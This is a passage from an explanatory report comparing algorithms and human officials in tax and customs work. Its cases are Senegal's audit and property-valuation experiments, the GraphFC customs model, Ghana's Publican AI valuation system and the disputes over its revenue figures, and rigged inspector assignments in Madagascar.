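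The "nearly five times" is mostly the same fact again. If 44% of audits bring in 14% of the money, the other 56% bring in 86%, and the ratio of the averages is:

(86 ÷ 56) ÷ (14 ÷ 44) = 4.8

A difference in average results doesn't show that data mining chooses badly. Officials might spend months on large companies while data matching generates quick checks on small errors, and the averages would then differ even if both methods chose perfectly. A fair comparison would have both methods choose from the same taxpayers for the same type of audit, and would count the cost of each audit.

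Trends over time are no easier to interpret. Another report by the Assemblée nationale shows that the results of French tax audits fell by 5.4% between 2015 and 2024, while tax receipts rose by 44%. AI may have failed to help, or it may have partly offset staff losses. The amount of evasion may also have changed. France has no estimate of it, so the Cour des comptes (2025) concluded that nobody can rigorously assess how well these initiatives work.

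### Officials against a valuation formula

The second Senegalese experiment concerned valuing property rather than choosing whom to audit. Property owners in Senegal pay an annual tax based on *rental value*, the rent that a property earns or could earn. Most leases in Dakar are informal, so the administration had no reliable record of rents and relied on officials to estimate them on site.

Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, compared two ways of valuing property during Dakar's first digital property census, which ran mainly from 2021 to 2023. They randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods, with about 41,600 properties, between the two methods. In half of the neighbourhoods, officials asked occupants about the rent and used their own judgement if they got no answer or one they didn't believe. In the other half, officials entered 18 visible features of each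 property on a tablet, such as the type of cladding and whether there was a garage. Software then calculated a value, which the officials did not see.

The researchers had licensed property assessors value 4,916 properties and fitted a formula to the results:

log(rental value) = constant + a × log(built area) + b × floors + effects of the visible features + effect of the neighbourhood

Built area is the building's footprint, measured from satellite images, multiplied by the number of floors. A second version of the formula omits the features that officials enter and uses only the area, number of floors and neighbourhood. In this test the number of floors still came from the assessors, but the results held when the researchers left height out.

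They then compared each method with the assessors' values for 2,289 properties. The formula with officials' inputs reduced the average error by 45%, and the one without them reduced it by 56%. The effect on tax bills was large:

| Who sets the value | Tax rate, cheapest fifth | Tax rate, most expensive fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| Formula with officials' inputs | 6.7% | 5.2% |
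| Formula without them | 5.4% | 6.6% |
| Rate the law intends | 4.4% | 8.6% |

These are median tax bills as a share of true rental value. Under the law, the rate should be lower for the cheapest properties because people who live in their own property get a discount. Under the officials' valuations, owners of the most expensive properties paid less than half the rate that owners of the cheapest paid.

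The formula without officials' inputs was more accurate in the field because officials often entered the wrong features, especially the type of cladding, for which they had six options. When assessors supplied the features, the full formula was more accurate, explaining 90% of the variation in values compared with 86% for the shorter one.

Bills also depended heavily on which official visited. Differences between officials explained 34% of the variation in errors when they set the values themselves, compared with 9% when they only entered the property's features.

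The assessors' valuations were used both to fit the formula and to measure its accuracy. If assessors systematically overvalue some kind of building, the formula will repeat the error and still be scored as accurate. To check whether the formula was only reproducing the valuations used to fit it, Knebelmann and colleagues tested it on other properties, and the results hardly changed. The assessors' values also matched the rents of fully rented properties fairly well, with a correlation of 0.74.

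### Ignorance, bribes and sympathy

Knebelmann and colleagues tested whether officials undervalue expensive houses because the owners bribe them. They showed officials photographs of a cheap property and an expensive one and asked for the rental value of each. Nobody could gain from a low answer, yet the officials valued the expensive property at less than a third of its true value on average. The implied tax rate was 1.8%, almost the same as the 1.7% in the real census.

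Bribery should also be more common when the official and the owner meet, which would make valuations lower. Among the most expensive fifth of properties, the median valuation was 31% of the true value when they met and 20% when they didn't, but this difference is too uncertain to support much of a conclusion. In a later survey, only 1% of owners said that anyone had asked them for a bribe.

Some officials may still have taken bribes, but ignorance of property values is enough to explain the pattern. Officials who rented their homes paid rents in the bottom 5% of the market on average, so most of them probably had little idea what a villa costs. They also had few chances to be corrupt, because a different agency delivered the bills and collected the tax. The result might not carry over to a country where the same person values the house and collects the tax.

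The photographs also revealed a bias. Officials valued the same property 31% lower when the researchers described its owner as retired rather than employed. Retired owners in the researchers' surveys did not have lower incomes or cheaper properties. Many officials seem to have thought the tax was unfair to retired owners, since 42% disagreed that a retired owner should have to pay it. That is a humane reason, but the officials' job was to estimate market rent, which doesn't depend on the owner's age.

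Officials did have an advantage in valuing the cheapest fifth of properties. Their median valuation was 83% of the true value, while both formulas' medians were more than 120%, so the formulas would overcharge many of the people least able to pay. The officials' average error on low-value properties was still larger than the formulas', but the gap narrowed when officials met the owner or the property was rented, probably because they could ask about the rent or look inside.

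Taxpayers had no strong objection to the formula. Half of the owners surveyed preferred it for the region, and 44.5% preferred it for their own property. Support ranged from 37% among owners of the cheapest properties to 58% among owners of the most expensive. Owners of the most expensive properties had the most to lose, but the survey didn't show them how the formula would affect their own bills. The best predictor of support was a belief that the formula would produce the lowest bill.

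In a hypothetical exercise, halving the bill made people 10 percentage points more willing to pay it, while the valuation method made no clear difference. Support for the formula rose slightly after people learned that it treats similar houses alike. In the real census, visits, complaints and appeals were slightly more common in neighbourhoods that used the formula, but this difference disappeared after researchers accounted for the size of the bill.

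Better valuations raised revenue by much less than they raised the tax assessed. Under the formula without officials' inputs, the tax assessed rose by 68% and total payments rose by 15%. Only about a quarter of owners paid any tax.

### Why the results differed

The two experiments differed in too many ways for a comparison to isolate a single cause, but each provides some evidence on the likely explanations.

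The property formula had *ground truth*, the correct answer against which to measure a judgement, for a representative sample of properties, while the audit score had no equivalent. To see how much this mattered, Knebelmann and colleagues refitted their formula to much less reliable values from surveys of owners and tenants. It then explained only 33% to 58% of the variation. It still appeared more accurate than officials, though only the difference in the median was statistically clear, and it no longer spread the tax burden more fairly than officials did between cheap and expensive properties. Good ground truth therefore explains much of the formula's success, but probably not all of it.

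Ground truth also affects who judges the comparison between algorithms and officials. In Dakar, independent assessors evaluated both. In the audit experiment, the inspectors being compared with the risk score also decided how much evasion to find in the cases it selected.

Valuing a house is also easier than finding evasion. Location and size explain most of the difference in rents, and buildings are visible in satellite images, while a firm can leave sales out of its books. But the early draft of the audit study suggests that missing data mattered more than the difficulty of the task. Audits chosen by the score were more likely to uncover evasion than those chosen by inspectors at firms with third-party data, such as customs records, and less likely at other firms. Such data was available for only about 28% of taxpayers. These early results are incomplete, so the finding needs confirmation.

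The score may have done worse partly because it measured how suspicious a firm looked rather than how much money an audit would find. It compared firms with others of similar size and treated low declared sales as a warning sign. Inspectors chose firms with sales about 50% larger on average, and if two firms hide the same share of their sales, an audit of the larger one brings in more. A score that ranked firms by expected yield might have come closer to the inspectors' results, although the modest gain predicted for machine learning suggests that it wouldn't have easily beaten them.

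The officials also had very different levels of expertise. Tax inspectors specialise in particular industries or areas, while the property officials were temporary workers with four days of training. In the early results, giving tax inspectors the researchers' combined data or a list of a firm's main risks did not help them find more evasion in desk audits. The inspectors may have already known what to look for, or they may have ignored the help.

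Better property officials would have narrowed the gap. When the researchers removed the 77 least accurate officials, about 39% of the total, the rest were no longer clearly worse than the formula that used officials' inputs. This is partly because a smaller sample makes any difference harder to detect. Officials with at least three years of higher education were more likely to be in the more accurate group. Training looked less promising, since neither a fact sheet about Dakar's property values nor practice improved officials' estimates.

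Licensed assessors in Dakar cost ten times as much per day as the officials, so the government couldn't send them to every house. The formula used a few thousand of the assessors' valuations to estimate property values across the whole city. The experiment therefore shows that software trained by experts can beat novices, but not that it can beat experts.

Once the property formula had the data, its values went straight onto the tax bills without anyone's cooperation. The audit score, however, depended on inspectors to open the cases it selected and work hard on them. The administration asked inspectors to alternate between their own cases and those the score selected, but couldn't enforce this. Firm size didn't explain why they carried out fewer of the score's audits. General hostility to data-driven selection didn't explain it either, since Knebelmann and colleagues report that 80% of inspectors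 in the audit study favoured it.

Missing audits could explain the whole 47% gap in detected evasion only if inspectors completed about 36% of the cases they chose themselves and 19% of those selected by the score. This assumes that an audit nobody carries out counts as finding nothing, and that completed audits find equal amounts however the cases were chosen. If inspectors instead completed 60% of their own cases, they completed 43% of the score-selected cases, a rate 28% lower, which alone would reduce detected evasion by 28%.

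That would be a very low completion rate, so the score's cases were probably worse as well, or inspectors put less effort into them. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, because inspectors could see which cases were not their own. The spreadsheet labelled both the score's cases and the random ones "New methods", which may have made inspectors less enthusiastic about them. Hiding the source of each case would have shown which explanation was right.

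### Dividing the work

An algorithm is likely to do better than an official when the agency can obtain correct answers for a representative sample of cases, a few facts that are hard to hide largely determine the answer, and the official is inexperienced. It also helps if the result takes effect without staff action. Experienced officials are likely to do better when records are limited, people have reasons to hide the facts, and success depends on a long investigation.

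Many tasks contain both kinds of case, so an agency can split them between an algorithm and officials. Senegal could use a score to choose which firms to audit among those with good third-party data and let inspectors choose among the rest, though nobody has tested this.

Adding officials' own property valuations to the formula improved its accuracy only a little, raising the share of estimates within 30% of the true value from 58% to 63%. The researchers suggest that officials value the cheapest fifth of properties, where they are less likely to overcharge, and that the formula be used without officials' input for the rest.

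This protection would cost money. Each franc spent on valuation would produce an estimated 463 francs of assessed tax under the split, compared with 798 if the formula valued everything and 133 if officials did. The protection would also be incomplete, because the agency would have to use the formula to identify the properties in the cheapest fifth. The formula would miss 17% of those properties, and their owners would still get bills that are too high.

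## How customs systems flag and value imports

Importers usually have a seller's invoice showing the price of their goods, whereas few property owners in Dakar had a lease, so someone had to estimate what each house would rent for. World trade rules require customs to start from the invoice price. But an invoice is easy to fake, and customs has to decide quickly whether to believe it.

### What an importer declares

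An importer, or a broker acting for them, files a declaration that describes the shipment. The duty then follows from a short calculation:

duty = customs value × duty rate

The duty rate depends on the *tariff code*, a number from an international list that sorts traded goods into thousands of categories. It also depends on the *origin*, the country that produced the goods, because many countries charge little or nothing on goods from their free-trade partners.

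An importer can therefore cheat on the value, the code or the origin. Ghana's Ministry of Finance's *2026 Mid Year Fiscal Policy Review* (2026) describes a case of each:

- *Undervaluation* means declaring less than the real price. A cement manufacturer declared clinker, the main ingredient of cement, at 3 US cents per kilogram. Its payment records showed that it had paid 7.5 cents.
- *Misclassification* means using the wrong tariff code. An importer declared specialised IT equipment under a code with a 10% duty when the correct one carried 20%.
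- *False origin* means naming the wrong country. A drinks company said its goods came from an African free-trade partner, which would have cut the duty from 20% to zero. Investigators found no payment to the supposed exporter. They also found that the parent company in Europe had recently shipped a similar quantity to the supposed country of origin.

Software compares each import declaration with other records and gives it a risk score. Ghana's system looks up prices online, compares the declared price with what the same exporter charged before, and checks whether the weight fits the goods. Customs then releases the shipments that look safe, asks for more documents on some of the others, and opens the rest.

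The right check depends on what the importer is suspected of lying about. Opening a container may reveal that the declared "spare parts" are washing machines, but inspecting a shipment of clinker won't show whether it cost 3 cents a kilogram or 7.5. Officials in Ghana needed bank records to prove that the declared price of clinker was false.

### Predicting both fraud and revenue

Customs services open very few shipments. *GraphFC* (Singh, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 40% of 90 countries physically inspect less than 5% of shipments. A model that learns only from inspected shipments therefore has little training data, and the paper reports that standard models performed much worse once the inspection rate fell below 30%.

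Their model, GraphFC, also learns from shipments that nobody inspected. It works in four steps:

1. Decision trees turn each declaration into features, such as "weighs more than 100 kg and contains fewer than five items".
2. The model links declarations that share an importer or a tariff code, and mixes information from linked declarations into each one.
3. It trains on all declarations, inspected or not, and learns to represent linked ones similarly. This step needs no inspection results.
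4. It trains on the inspected declarations to predict both the probability of undervaluation and the extra revenue an inspection would bring in.

In the last step, the model tries to minimise:

total error = error in predicting fraud + α × error in predicting revenue + a penalty for large model weights

The number α sets how much the revenue prediction matters. The penalty discourages the model from memorising its few examples.

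The researchers tested GraphFC on data from three unnamed countries, with between 1.4 and 2.4 million declarations each. They hid 95% of the inspection results from the earlier years, trained the model on what was left, and had it score the most recent year. The results if customs had inspected the 5% of declarations with the highest scores:

| Country | Undervalued declarations in the data | Precision | Frauds found | Lost revenue found |
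|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2% | 3.0% | 11.8% | 17.0% |
| B | 4.1% | 20.0% | 40.5% | 30.4% |
| C | 8.2% | 53.5% | 28.2% | 44.5% |

The model found between two and eight times as many frauds as inspecting 5% of shipments at random, which would find about 5% of them. In country A, however, 97 of every 100 shipments it flagged were false positives. An older model called DATE did slightly better there.

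In country B, training the model on uninspected shipments raised its precision from 25% to 40% when customs inspected only the top 1% of shipments.

For customs too, finding the most frauds is a different goal from finding the most lost revenue. In country B, the model caught 40.5% of frauds but only 30.4% of the lost revenue, so the frauds it caught were smaller on average than those it missed. Another version of the model caught fewer frauds there (36.2%) but more of the lost revenue (33.4%).

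A fraudster with a bad record can register a new company, so Singh and colleagues also tested the models on importers that were not in the training data. Almost half of the importers in country B's test data were new. When each model flagged the 1% of these importers' declarations that it scored highest, 54% of GraphFC's flags were correct, compared with 7% of DATE's. In country A, though, DATE again did better.

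These results probably overstate how well the model would work in practice. The researchers chose at random which inspection results to keep, so the test avoided the selective labels problem that a real customs service would face. The test also covered only undervaluation and relied on customs officers' records, so it counted a shipment as honest if the officers had missed the fraud.

### X-rays and trade routes

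Customs services use scanners to find undeclared goods, which a model that compares prices can't detect, but finding time to review the images is difficult. The WTO, which oversees world trade rules, reports that Lithuania's customs service has around 1,000 X-ray images of trucks and railway wagons to review on a day when all its border posts are open. A train can have about 60 wagons, and analysts have up to 30 minutes to review them all, or about 30 seconds each.

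Customs analysts in Lithuania used to spend some of their time on clerical work, such as matching each wagon with its declaration by hand. A mistake could send inspectors to the wrong wagon and let the suspicious one through. The country's AI system, DIRVA, now rejects unusable images of wagons, identifies the type of vehicle, reads its number and finds the declaration. It then gives the image a risk score, draws a box around anything suspicious and ranks the wagons, and an analyst decides which ones to open.

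DIRVA took about two years to build and introduce, and cost around €2.2 million. Inspectors record what they find, which gives the developers data for improving it. But if inspectors mostly open the wagons that DIRVA ranks highly, the developers will learn much more about its false alarms than about what it misses.

The United States is more worried about where goods come from. Its tariffs on Chinese goods give exporters a reason to send them through a third country and relabel them, which is known as illegal *transshipment*. Fortune's *Trump trade enforcers deploy AI in tariff evasion crackdown* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Trump administration was developing an AI "detective border". The system would compare shipments with past routes, check whether a factory could produce what it exports, trace who owns the factory, and look for mismatches in packaging and X-ray images.

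The White House has published estimates of illegal transshipment, but these are not results from the system. The supply-chain company Exiger put it at about $75 billion in the year to February 2026, with lost tariffs of $19 billion to $34 billion. Fortune notes that nobody knows how much of the shift in trade is illicit. Many companies moved real production out of China after the first round of tariffs, often to Chinese-owned factories in countries such as Vietnam. A relabelling operation and a new factory can both have Chinese owners and a sudden rise in exports, so the check on production capacity will probably matter most.

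### Ghana's Publican AI

Ghana has gone much further than flagging imports. Its customs revenue fell 12.7% short of target in the first half of 2025, according to MyJoyOnline (2025), and the finance minister promised to use AI at the ports. Customs piloted the resulting system, Publican AI, in January and February 2026 and made it mandatory on March 12.

Officials justify the AI platform at Ghana's ports by pointing to a gap between payments abroad and declared imports. Between 2020 and 2025, banks sent $127 billion out of Ghana while importers declared only $52 billion of goods, according to Tech Labari's *Controversy Brewing at Ghana’s Ports After Integration of a Controversial AI Platform*. Some of the $75 billion gap is surely fraud, but it isn't a measure of undervaluation because money also leaves a country to pay for services, loans and dividends.

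In April, Anthony Sarpong, head of the Ghana Revenue Authority (GRA), explained how the Publican AI software checks import prices (Agyeman, 2026, *Publican Ai flags risks, doesn’t set import values*). The software finds the lowest and highest prices at which a product has sold around the world. It passes a declaration within that range and flags one below it for an officer. Sarpong accepted that a flagged importer may have got a good deal.

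He also says that Publican cuts two hours of work to five minutes. The two hours is the time staff spent researching a price after the importer had submitted the documents, so the claim covers one step of clearance. It also seems to be more of a design target than a measurement, because Sarpong gave the same figures before the launch. Ghanaian Times' *AI trade analytics rollout to boost customs revenue by 45%* reports him saying then that the old process took "up to" two hours. By April, in an interview that MyJoyOnline quotes, this had become "not less than" two hours.

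The saving could still be large. Ghana's Ministry of Finance says that 24% of about 366,000 declarations triggered more than one warning and needed an officer's review. If each review still takes two hours, the average is:

5 minutes + 24% × 120 minutes = about 34 minutes

That would be a big improvement on two hours for everyone, although an importer who disputes the result may wait for days.

### A suggestion that officers can't lower

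The March directive requires officers to use Publican's output as the primary basis for their decisions, according to GhanaWeb's *GRA orders mandatory use of Publican AI system for all import clearances* (2026). They may not complete an assessment below the system's figure. If an officer's own valuation is equal or higher, the officer's figure applies. Officers who don't use the system as their main tool may face disciplinary action.

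An importer who disagrees with the system must take the dispute, with supporting documents, to the Publican AI Secretariat in Accra, the capital, as officers at the port can't hear appeals. Tech Labari reports that any value below the machine's needs central sign-off. According to Akenteng (2026), in *All you need to know about Ghana’s Publican AI System*, freight forwarders complain that the committee sits only twice a week and that they have to travel to it from as far away as Paga, on the northern border.

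Yet officials say that Publican only advises. Sarpong said on April 10 that it "does not determine values" and that customs officers make the final decision. Two weeks later Samuel Akrofi, an assistant commissioner, told a radio programme that Publican's decisions were "not sacrosanct" and that customs can change them or set them aside, MyJoyOnline reports. He added that in several cases staff reassess its recommendations and amend them where necessary. An importer can object and attach receipts, contracts, bank transactions or letters of credit. Customs sets aside the AI's figure if it can authenticate these documents.

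Both accounts can be true if "customs" means the organisation as a whole. The GRA can set Publican's value aside, but under the directive the officer handling the shipment can only accept it or go higher. For the importer at the port, Publican's value therefore applies unless they win a dispute in Accra. Akrofi's remarks suggest that practice has softened since March, but that would not amount to permission for the officer to accept a genuine invoice.

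Suppose an importer has an invoice for $10,000, Publican values the goods at $15,000, and the duty rate is 20%.

| | Value | Duty at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Publican | $15,000 | $3,000 |
| Difference | $5,000 | $1,000 |

If the importer really paid $15,000, Publican has recovered $1,000 that the state would have lost. If they paid $10,000, they are paying an effective rate of 30%. They could appeal, but if the trip to Accra and the extra storage cost more than $1,000, they would lose money even if they won.

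A third possibility is that the importer really paid $20,000. In that case they still avoid $1,000 of duty and learn what figure customs will accept next time. Keeping the benchmarks secret makes that figure harder to learn, but it also makes the benchmarks harder for honest importers to challenge.

A rule that lets officers raise values but not lower them also turns ordinary errors into extra revenue. Suppose three honest importers each pay $10,000 for similar goods, and the machine values the goods at $8,000, $10,000 and $12,000. Its estimates are right on average, but customs accepts the first two invoices and raises the third to $12,000, so the average taxed value is $10,667, or 6.7% too high.

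The one-way rule stops an officer from agreeing on a low value with a broker in return for a bribe. An agency could get much of the same protection by letting officers accept a lower value only if they attach the bank record and a second officer confirms it.

### What the transaction-value rule allows

Under the WTO's Customs Valuation Agreement, which binds Ghana, customs value should normally be the *transaction value*, the price actually paid or payable for goods sold for export to the importing country, adjusted for items such as royalties. A buyer who negotiates an unusually low price therefore pays duty on that price.

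Customs may reject the transaction value if, for example, the buyer and seller are related and this affected the price. It may also ask for evidence when it has reason to doubt a declaration, and reject the declared value if the answer leaves reasonable doubt. Before making a final decision, it must give the importer its grounds, in writing if requested, and a fair chance to respond.

After rejecting a declared value, customs must work through a list of substitutes in a set order. The first is the transaction value of identical goods sold for export to the same country at about the same time, and the second is that of similar goods. If customs finds several such prices, it must use the lowest. Later methods start from the resale price in the importing country or from the cost of production. If these all fail, customs may use any reasonable method consistent with the Agreement, but it may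 not use minimum values or any system that takes the higher of two alternative values.

Under these rules, Publican may flag the $10,000 invoice, and an officer may ask for the bank transfer. If the transfer and the other documents confirm that the importer paid $10,000 in an ordinary sale, the customs value is $10,000, even if everyone else paid $15,000. If the importer can't support the invoice, customs may reject it. Customs could then use $15,000 only if it were the lowest price of identical goods sold to Ghana or came from one of the later methods.

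The process Sarpong describes, in which the machine flags and an officer investigates, fits the Agreement. The directive, read literally, does not, because it makes officers start from the machine's figure instead of the invoice and use whichever is higher. An appeal can correct the result, but the importer shouldn't have to win one to have the normal rule applied.

Eric Amoah Amponsah of the Ghana Institute of Freight Forwarders makes a similar objection in *Publican AI may distort import values, increase costs* (Narh, 2026). He says the system picks prices arbitrarily and "strikes a median", and compares this with buying a bottle of water for 5 cedis in a shop and paying duty on the 50 cedis that a hotel charges. If he is right about the median, the method breaks the lowest-price rule and will overvalue many honest purchases. Sarpong describes a method much more favourable to importers,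 in which any price within the range passes. The two accounts are compatible only if the system uses the range to decide which importers to flag and the median to decide what they owe.

Amponsah goes too far, however, when he says that customs must always use the invoice. In the clinker case, the company declared 3 cents but paid 7.5 cents, so the transaction value was 7.5 cents. Customs applied the transaction value rule by rejecting the declared price.

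The problem predates AI. MyJoyOnline reports that under the old system, officials often relied on benchmark values and price lists because they couldn't verify invoices. If Publican helps them trace actual payments, it could bring Ghana closer to complying with the Agreement.

### Traders against and for

Many traders opposed the system within weeks. On March 31, the Ashanti Business Owners Association called for its suspension because importers could not see how it reached its figures. GhanaWeb's *TAGG threatens mass industrial action over 'Publican AI' Customs system* (2026) reports that the Traders Advocacy Group Ghana announced plans for industrial action over duty assessments it considered excessive. Others said they could no longer work out the cost of a shipment before ordering it, which is a problem for businesses that have already agreed on selling prices with customers.

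The Importers and Exporters Association of Ghana, by contrast, endorsed the system in April after talks with the GRA, though it had raised concerns in December 2025. Its executive secretary, Samson Asaki Awingobit, gave a good reason in August when he said that, under the old system, two traders importing identical goods could get different bills depending on which officer handled them (Nunoo, 2026, *Publican AI increases assessed customs collections by $300m*). Honest importers also gain when competitors can no longer get away with paying half the duty.

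But the association shares several of the critics' complaints. It says disputes take too long and similar consignments still get different assessments, perhaps because the system follows live prices. The association wants deadlines for appeals, regular recalibration of the price database and published performance reports, and says its continued support depends on improvements. Awingobit has also worried about arbitrary increases for small importers, according to Radio Univers' *Importers Association backs publican AI rollout for fairer port system*.

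Deadlines would reduce the cost of a dispute, and so would another part of the Valuation Agreement. If customs needs more time to settle a value, the importer can take the goods in the meantime, leaving a deposit or guarantee if customs asks for one. The importer in the example could then argue over $1,000 without paying for storage.

### What the revenue figures measure

Officials have given several figures for how much Publican raises. They sound alike, but they compare different things.

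Before the launch, Sarpong said that pilot studies had shown revenue increases of 40 to 45%. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing which shipments the pilots covered. If they concentrated on goods that importers often undervalue, the result is weak evidence about other goods. The official increase for January to mid-July 2026 was 17.5%, less than half as much.

The finance minister, Cassiel Ato Forson, told Parliament in July that monthly customs revenue had risen by about 17%, MyJoyOnline (2026) reports. The closest figure in his ministry's own review is 17.5%, but it compares amounts owed rather than revenue over time. Customs assessed $2,034 million with Publican's help, $303 million more than the $1,731 million that importers would have owed on their own declarations.

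That comparison assumes that, without Publican, customs would have accepted every declaration. In fact, officers were raising declared values long before 2026. If they used to add 10%, the improvement due to Publican would be:

117.5 ÷ 110 − 1 = 6.8%

Nobody has published how much the old officers added, so the real improvement could be anywhere from zero to 17.5%. The figure is also based on duty assessed, which may differ from duty collected after importers appeal.

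In September, Sarpong said that average monthly revenue had risen from about $350 million before the reform to over $450 million, according to Graphic Online's *AI boosts customs revenue by $100m monthly* (2026). These figures compare revenue before and after the reform, so they include the effects of everything else that changed, and Sarpong also credited administrative reforms. Ghana's Ministry of Finance attributes an average of only $63 million a month to Publican between March and June.

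The ministry's monthly figures suggest that Publican's changes to declared values don't explain the whole increase. Importers' own declarations alone would have produced $430 million in May and $438 million in June, at least $80 million above the old average. Ghana may have imported more, or importers may have declared more honestly because they knew that Publican would check their values. More honest declarations would be a success for the system that the 17.5% figure doesn't include, but the totals don't show how much of the increase came from each.

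In July, the Ghana Revenue Authority's *2026 Newsletter 2* (2026) credited Publican with an additional GH¢1 billion in customs revenue. In October, Ghana's delegation told a tax conference in Jakarta that the system had raised that much in April alone, according to allAfrica's *Ghana* (2026). The ministry's figure for April is $51.6 million, or about GH¢600 million at the November exchange rate of 11.68 cedis to the dollar given in The Rio Times' *Ghana Aims to Cut US$3.5 Billion Food Bill* (2026).

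Customs revenue would probably have risen without Publican. An opinion piece, GhanaWeb's *President Mahama GRA and MoF must terminate Truedare Customs deal*, puts customs revenue for 2025 at GH¢56 billion and projects about GH¢68 billion for 2026 from past growth alone. That would be nearly GH¢5.7 billion a month, slightly more than the GH¢5.3 billion to GH¢5.5 billion that the ministry reports with Publican. The projection is crude, partly because it ignores the rise of the cedi, which reduces revenue from goods priced in dollars. But it shows how much Publican's apparent effect depends on what revenue is assumed to have been without it.

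allAfrica's *Ghana* (2026) reports that in late November the head of customs said there was still a revenue gap of GH¢14.35 billion to close by the end of December. Even two full months at the mid-year rate would bring in only about GH¢11 billion. Neither this gap nor the higher revenue earlier in the year shows whether Publican has worked.

### How Ghana could find out

Revenue figures, however accurate, can't show whether Publican's values are correct, because a system that doubled every declared value would score well on all of them.

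The ministry's one argument for Publican's accuracy is that it raised the total value of imports by 6.3% but the duty assessed by 17.5%. The ministry takes this as evidence that the system targets risky goods instead of raising values indiscriminately. The larger rise in duty does suggest that the increases fell mainly on goods with high duty rates, or moved goods into higher-duty codes. But the pattern would be the same if the system overvalued high-duty goods.

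The ministry also lists 20 shipments that importers declared at a total of $10 million and Publican valued at $27 million. It calls the $17 million difference "revenue at risk", but this is a difference in value. At a duty rate of 20%, the revenue would be $3.4 million. Twelve of the 20 shipments are clinker, and Publican valued most of these at about twice the declared price. Either importers commonly undervalue clinker or Publican's price for it is too high. The payment records in the 3-cent case support the first explanation, but they cover only one importer.

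Some of the success stories need checking too. The ministry says correcting the tariff code on the IT equipment, which the importer had valued at more than $3 million, generated over GH¢48 million in duty. That is about $4 million, but a 20% duty on $3 million would be only $600,000. The new code alone can't explain the difference. The goods may have been worth far more than $3 million, or the sum may include other taxes and penalties.

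Measuring Publican's effect on revenue would require a comparison group. The GRA had planned to start at the port of Tema before extending the system elsewhere, so it could have compared the change at Tema with the change at ports still using the old method. Even now, it could run Publican on every declaration but hide the results from officers for a few hundred chosen at random, and see what they assess without it.

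Measuring Publican's accuracy would require knowing the true values of shipments, and Ghana is unusually well placed to find them. Officials can already compare customs declarations with the forms that importers use to send money abroad. In one case they found transformers declared to customs at $8,300 but priced at $105,653.55 on the other form. If they traced the payments for random samples of flagged and unflagged declarations, they could calculate Publican's precision and estimate how much fraud it misses. They would also learn how often it overvalues an honestly declared shipment, which neither the revenue figures nor a list of the worst offenders can show.

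The answer matters more if the system's vendor, Truedare Investments, earns a share of the proceeds. According to MyJoyOnline, former member of parliament Joseph Cudjoe says he has heard that the company may receive 13%. The share is unconfirmed, and critics have gone to court to get the contract released. On the ministry's figures, 13% of the additional revenue up to mid-July would be about $39 million, and every overvaluation that an importer didn't contest would increase the vendor's payment.

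Ghana is also introducing a central technical review of AI systems that public bodies acquire. According to MyJoyOnline's *Ghana to review all public-sector AI acquisitions under new directive*, the review will cover data protection, cybersecurity, compatibility with other systems, sustainability and the transfer of skills to local staff, but accuracy is not listed.

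## What automation does about corrupt officials and lost expertise

In Ghana, port officers can't value goods below the software's figure, which limits what a bribed officer can offer an importer. Madagascar tried to stop such deals at an earlier stage by having software assign an inspector to each shipment. If a broker can't choose the inspector, it is much harder to agree on a bribe before the goods arrive.

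Madagascar's customs software, which more than 100 customs services use, assigns declarations to inspectors at random by default, allowing for workload. In Toamasina, the country's main port, people inside customs rigged the assignment. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) shows how to detect this from ordinary customs records.

### Testing for rigged assignments

The software is supposed to give each new declaration to whichever inspector is logged in and has the fewest cases pending. Fast inspectors therefore get more declarations than slow ones, but any one inspector's share should be about the same for every broker. The researchers calculated for each pair:

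excess share = inspector's share of this broker's declarations − inspector's share of all declarations

In an invented example, four inspectors work at a port and one broker files 100 declarations in six months.

| Inspector | Share of all declarations | Expected from this broker | Actual | Excess share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40 | 28 | −12 points |
| B | 30% | 30 | 20 | −10 points |
| C | 20% | 20 | 45 | +25 points |
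| D | 10% | 10 | 7 | −3 points |

If declarations were assigned at random, C would get 45 or more of these less than once in a million tries. But if the broker had filed only 10 declarations and C had got four, the 20-point excess would mean very little, because C would get four or more by luck about 12% of the time.

So the researchers left out brokers with fewer than 50 declarations per half-year and, for the rest, simulated random assignment thousands of times. They flagged a pair only if it occurred more often than in 99% of the simulations. Between January 2015 and November 2017, flagged pairs handled 10% of the port's declarations.

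### What the favoured inspectors did

An excess of meetings doesn't prove corruption, so the researchers also examined the contents of the declarations and how inspectors treated them. For every 10 percentage points of excess share, the risk score was about half a point higher on a scale of 1 to 9, and declared prices were 5.9% lower relative to what other importers declared for the same goods. Yet inspectors cleared these declarations 20% faster, or about four hours sooner, and were 2.8 percentage points less likely to report fraud, a large drop given that they reported fraud in only 8% of declarations overall.

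The risk scores came from GasyNet, a public-private partnership that analyses risk for Malagasy customs. Its software correctly rated the suspicious declarations as riskier, but the inspectors cleared them anyway.

Chalendard and colleagues never observed a bribe, but they tested several innocent explanations, such as inspectors trusting brokers they knew well, being too busy to check properly, or specialising in certain goods. None of these explained the pattern. The pattern also disappeared where cheating would gain nothing. Flagged inspector-broker pairs handled none of the untaxed imports and only 1% of imports by trusted traders, whose goods inspectors don't check.

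The port manager reassigned only 6% of declarations by hand, and the software's first assignments were already skewed, which suggests that the IT department was mainly responsible. An outside auditor noticed that someone was using the system's administrator account several times a day, when a few times a year would be normal. The auditor also saw long queues outside the office of the head of IT, who had no obvious reason to receive visitors.

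The researchers estimate that flagged declarations would have produced 26% more tax without the scheme. These declarations already paid about 9% more tax than average because they were larger and more heavily taxed, so the loss to the port was roughly:

10.3% of declarations × 26% × 1.09 = 2.9% of taxes collected

The paper rounds this to 3%, which covers only the extra evasion linked to rigged assignments. The World Bank's *Customs Reforms in Madagascar* puts the loss from all customs fraud in 2014 at at least 30% of non-oil customs revenue, so most fraud probably didn't depend on this scheme.

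In a typical half-year, two inspectors accounted for 55% of the losses and five brokers for 71.5%. The inspectors responsible were hard to spot because they brought in more tax per declaration than their honest colleagues. They had arranged to receive the most valuable shipments, which yield more tax even when undervalued than honestly declared shipments of cheap goods. A manager who ranked staff by revenue and speed might have rated them highly.

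### Someone else runs the lottery

After seeing the early results, the director general of customs suspended the head of IT and sanctioned several inspectors. In November 2017 he handed the assignment of declarations to GasyNet, which used its own software.

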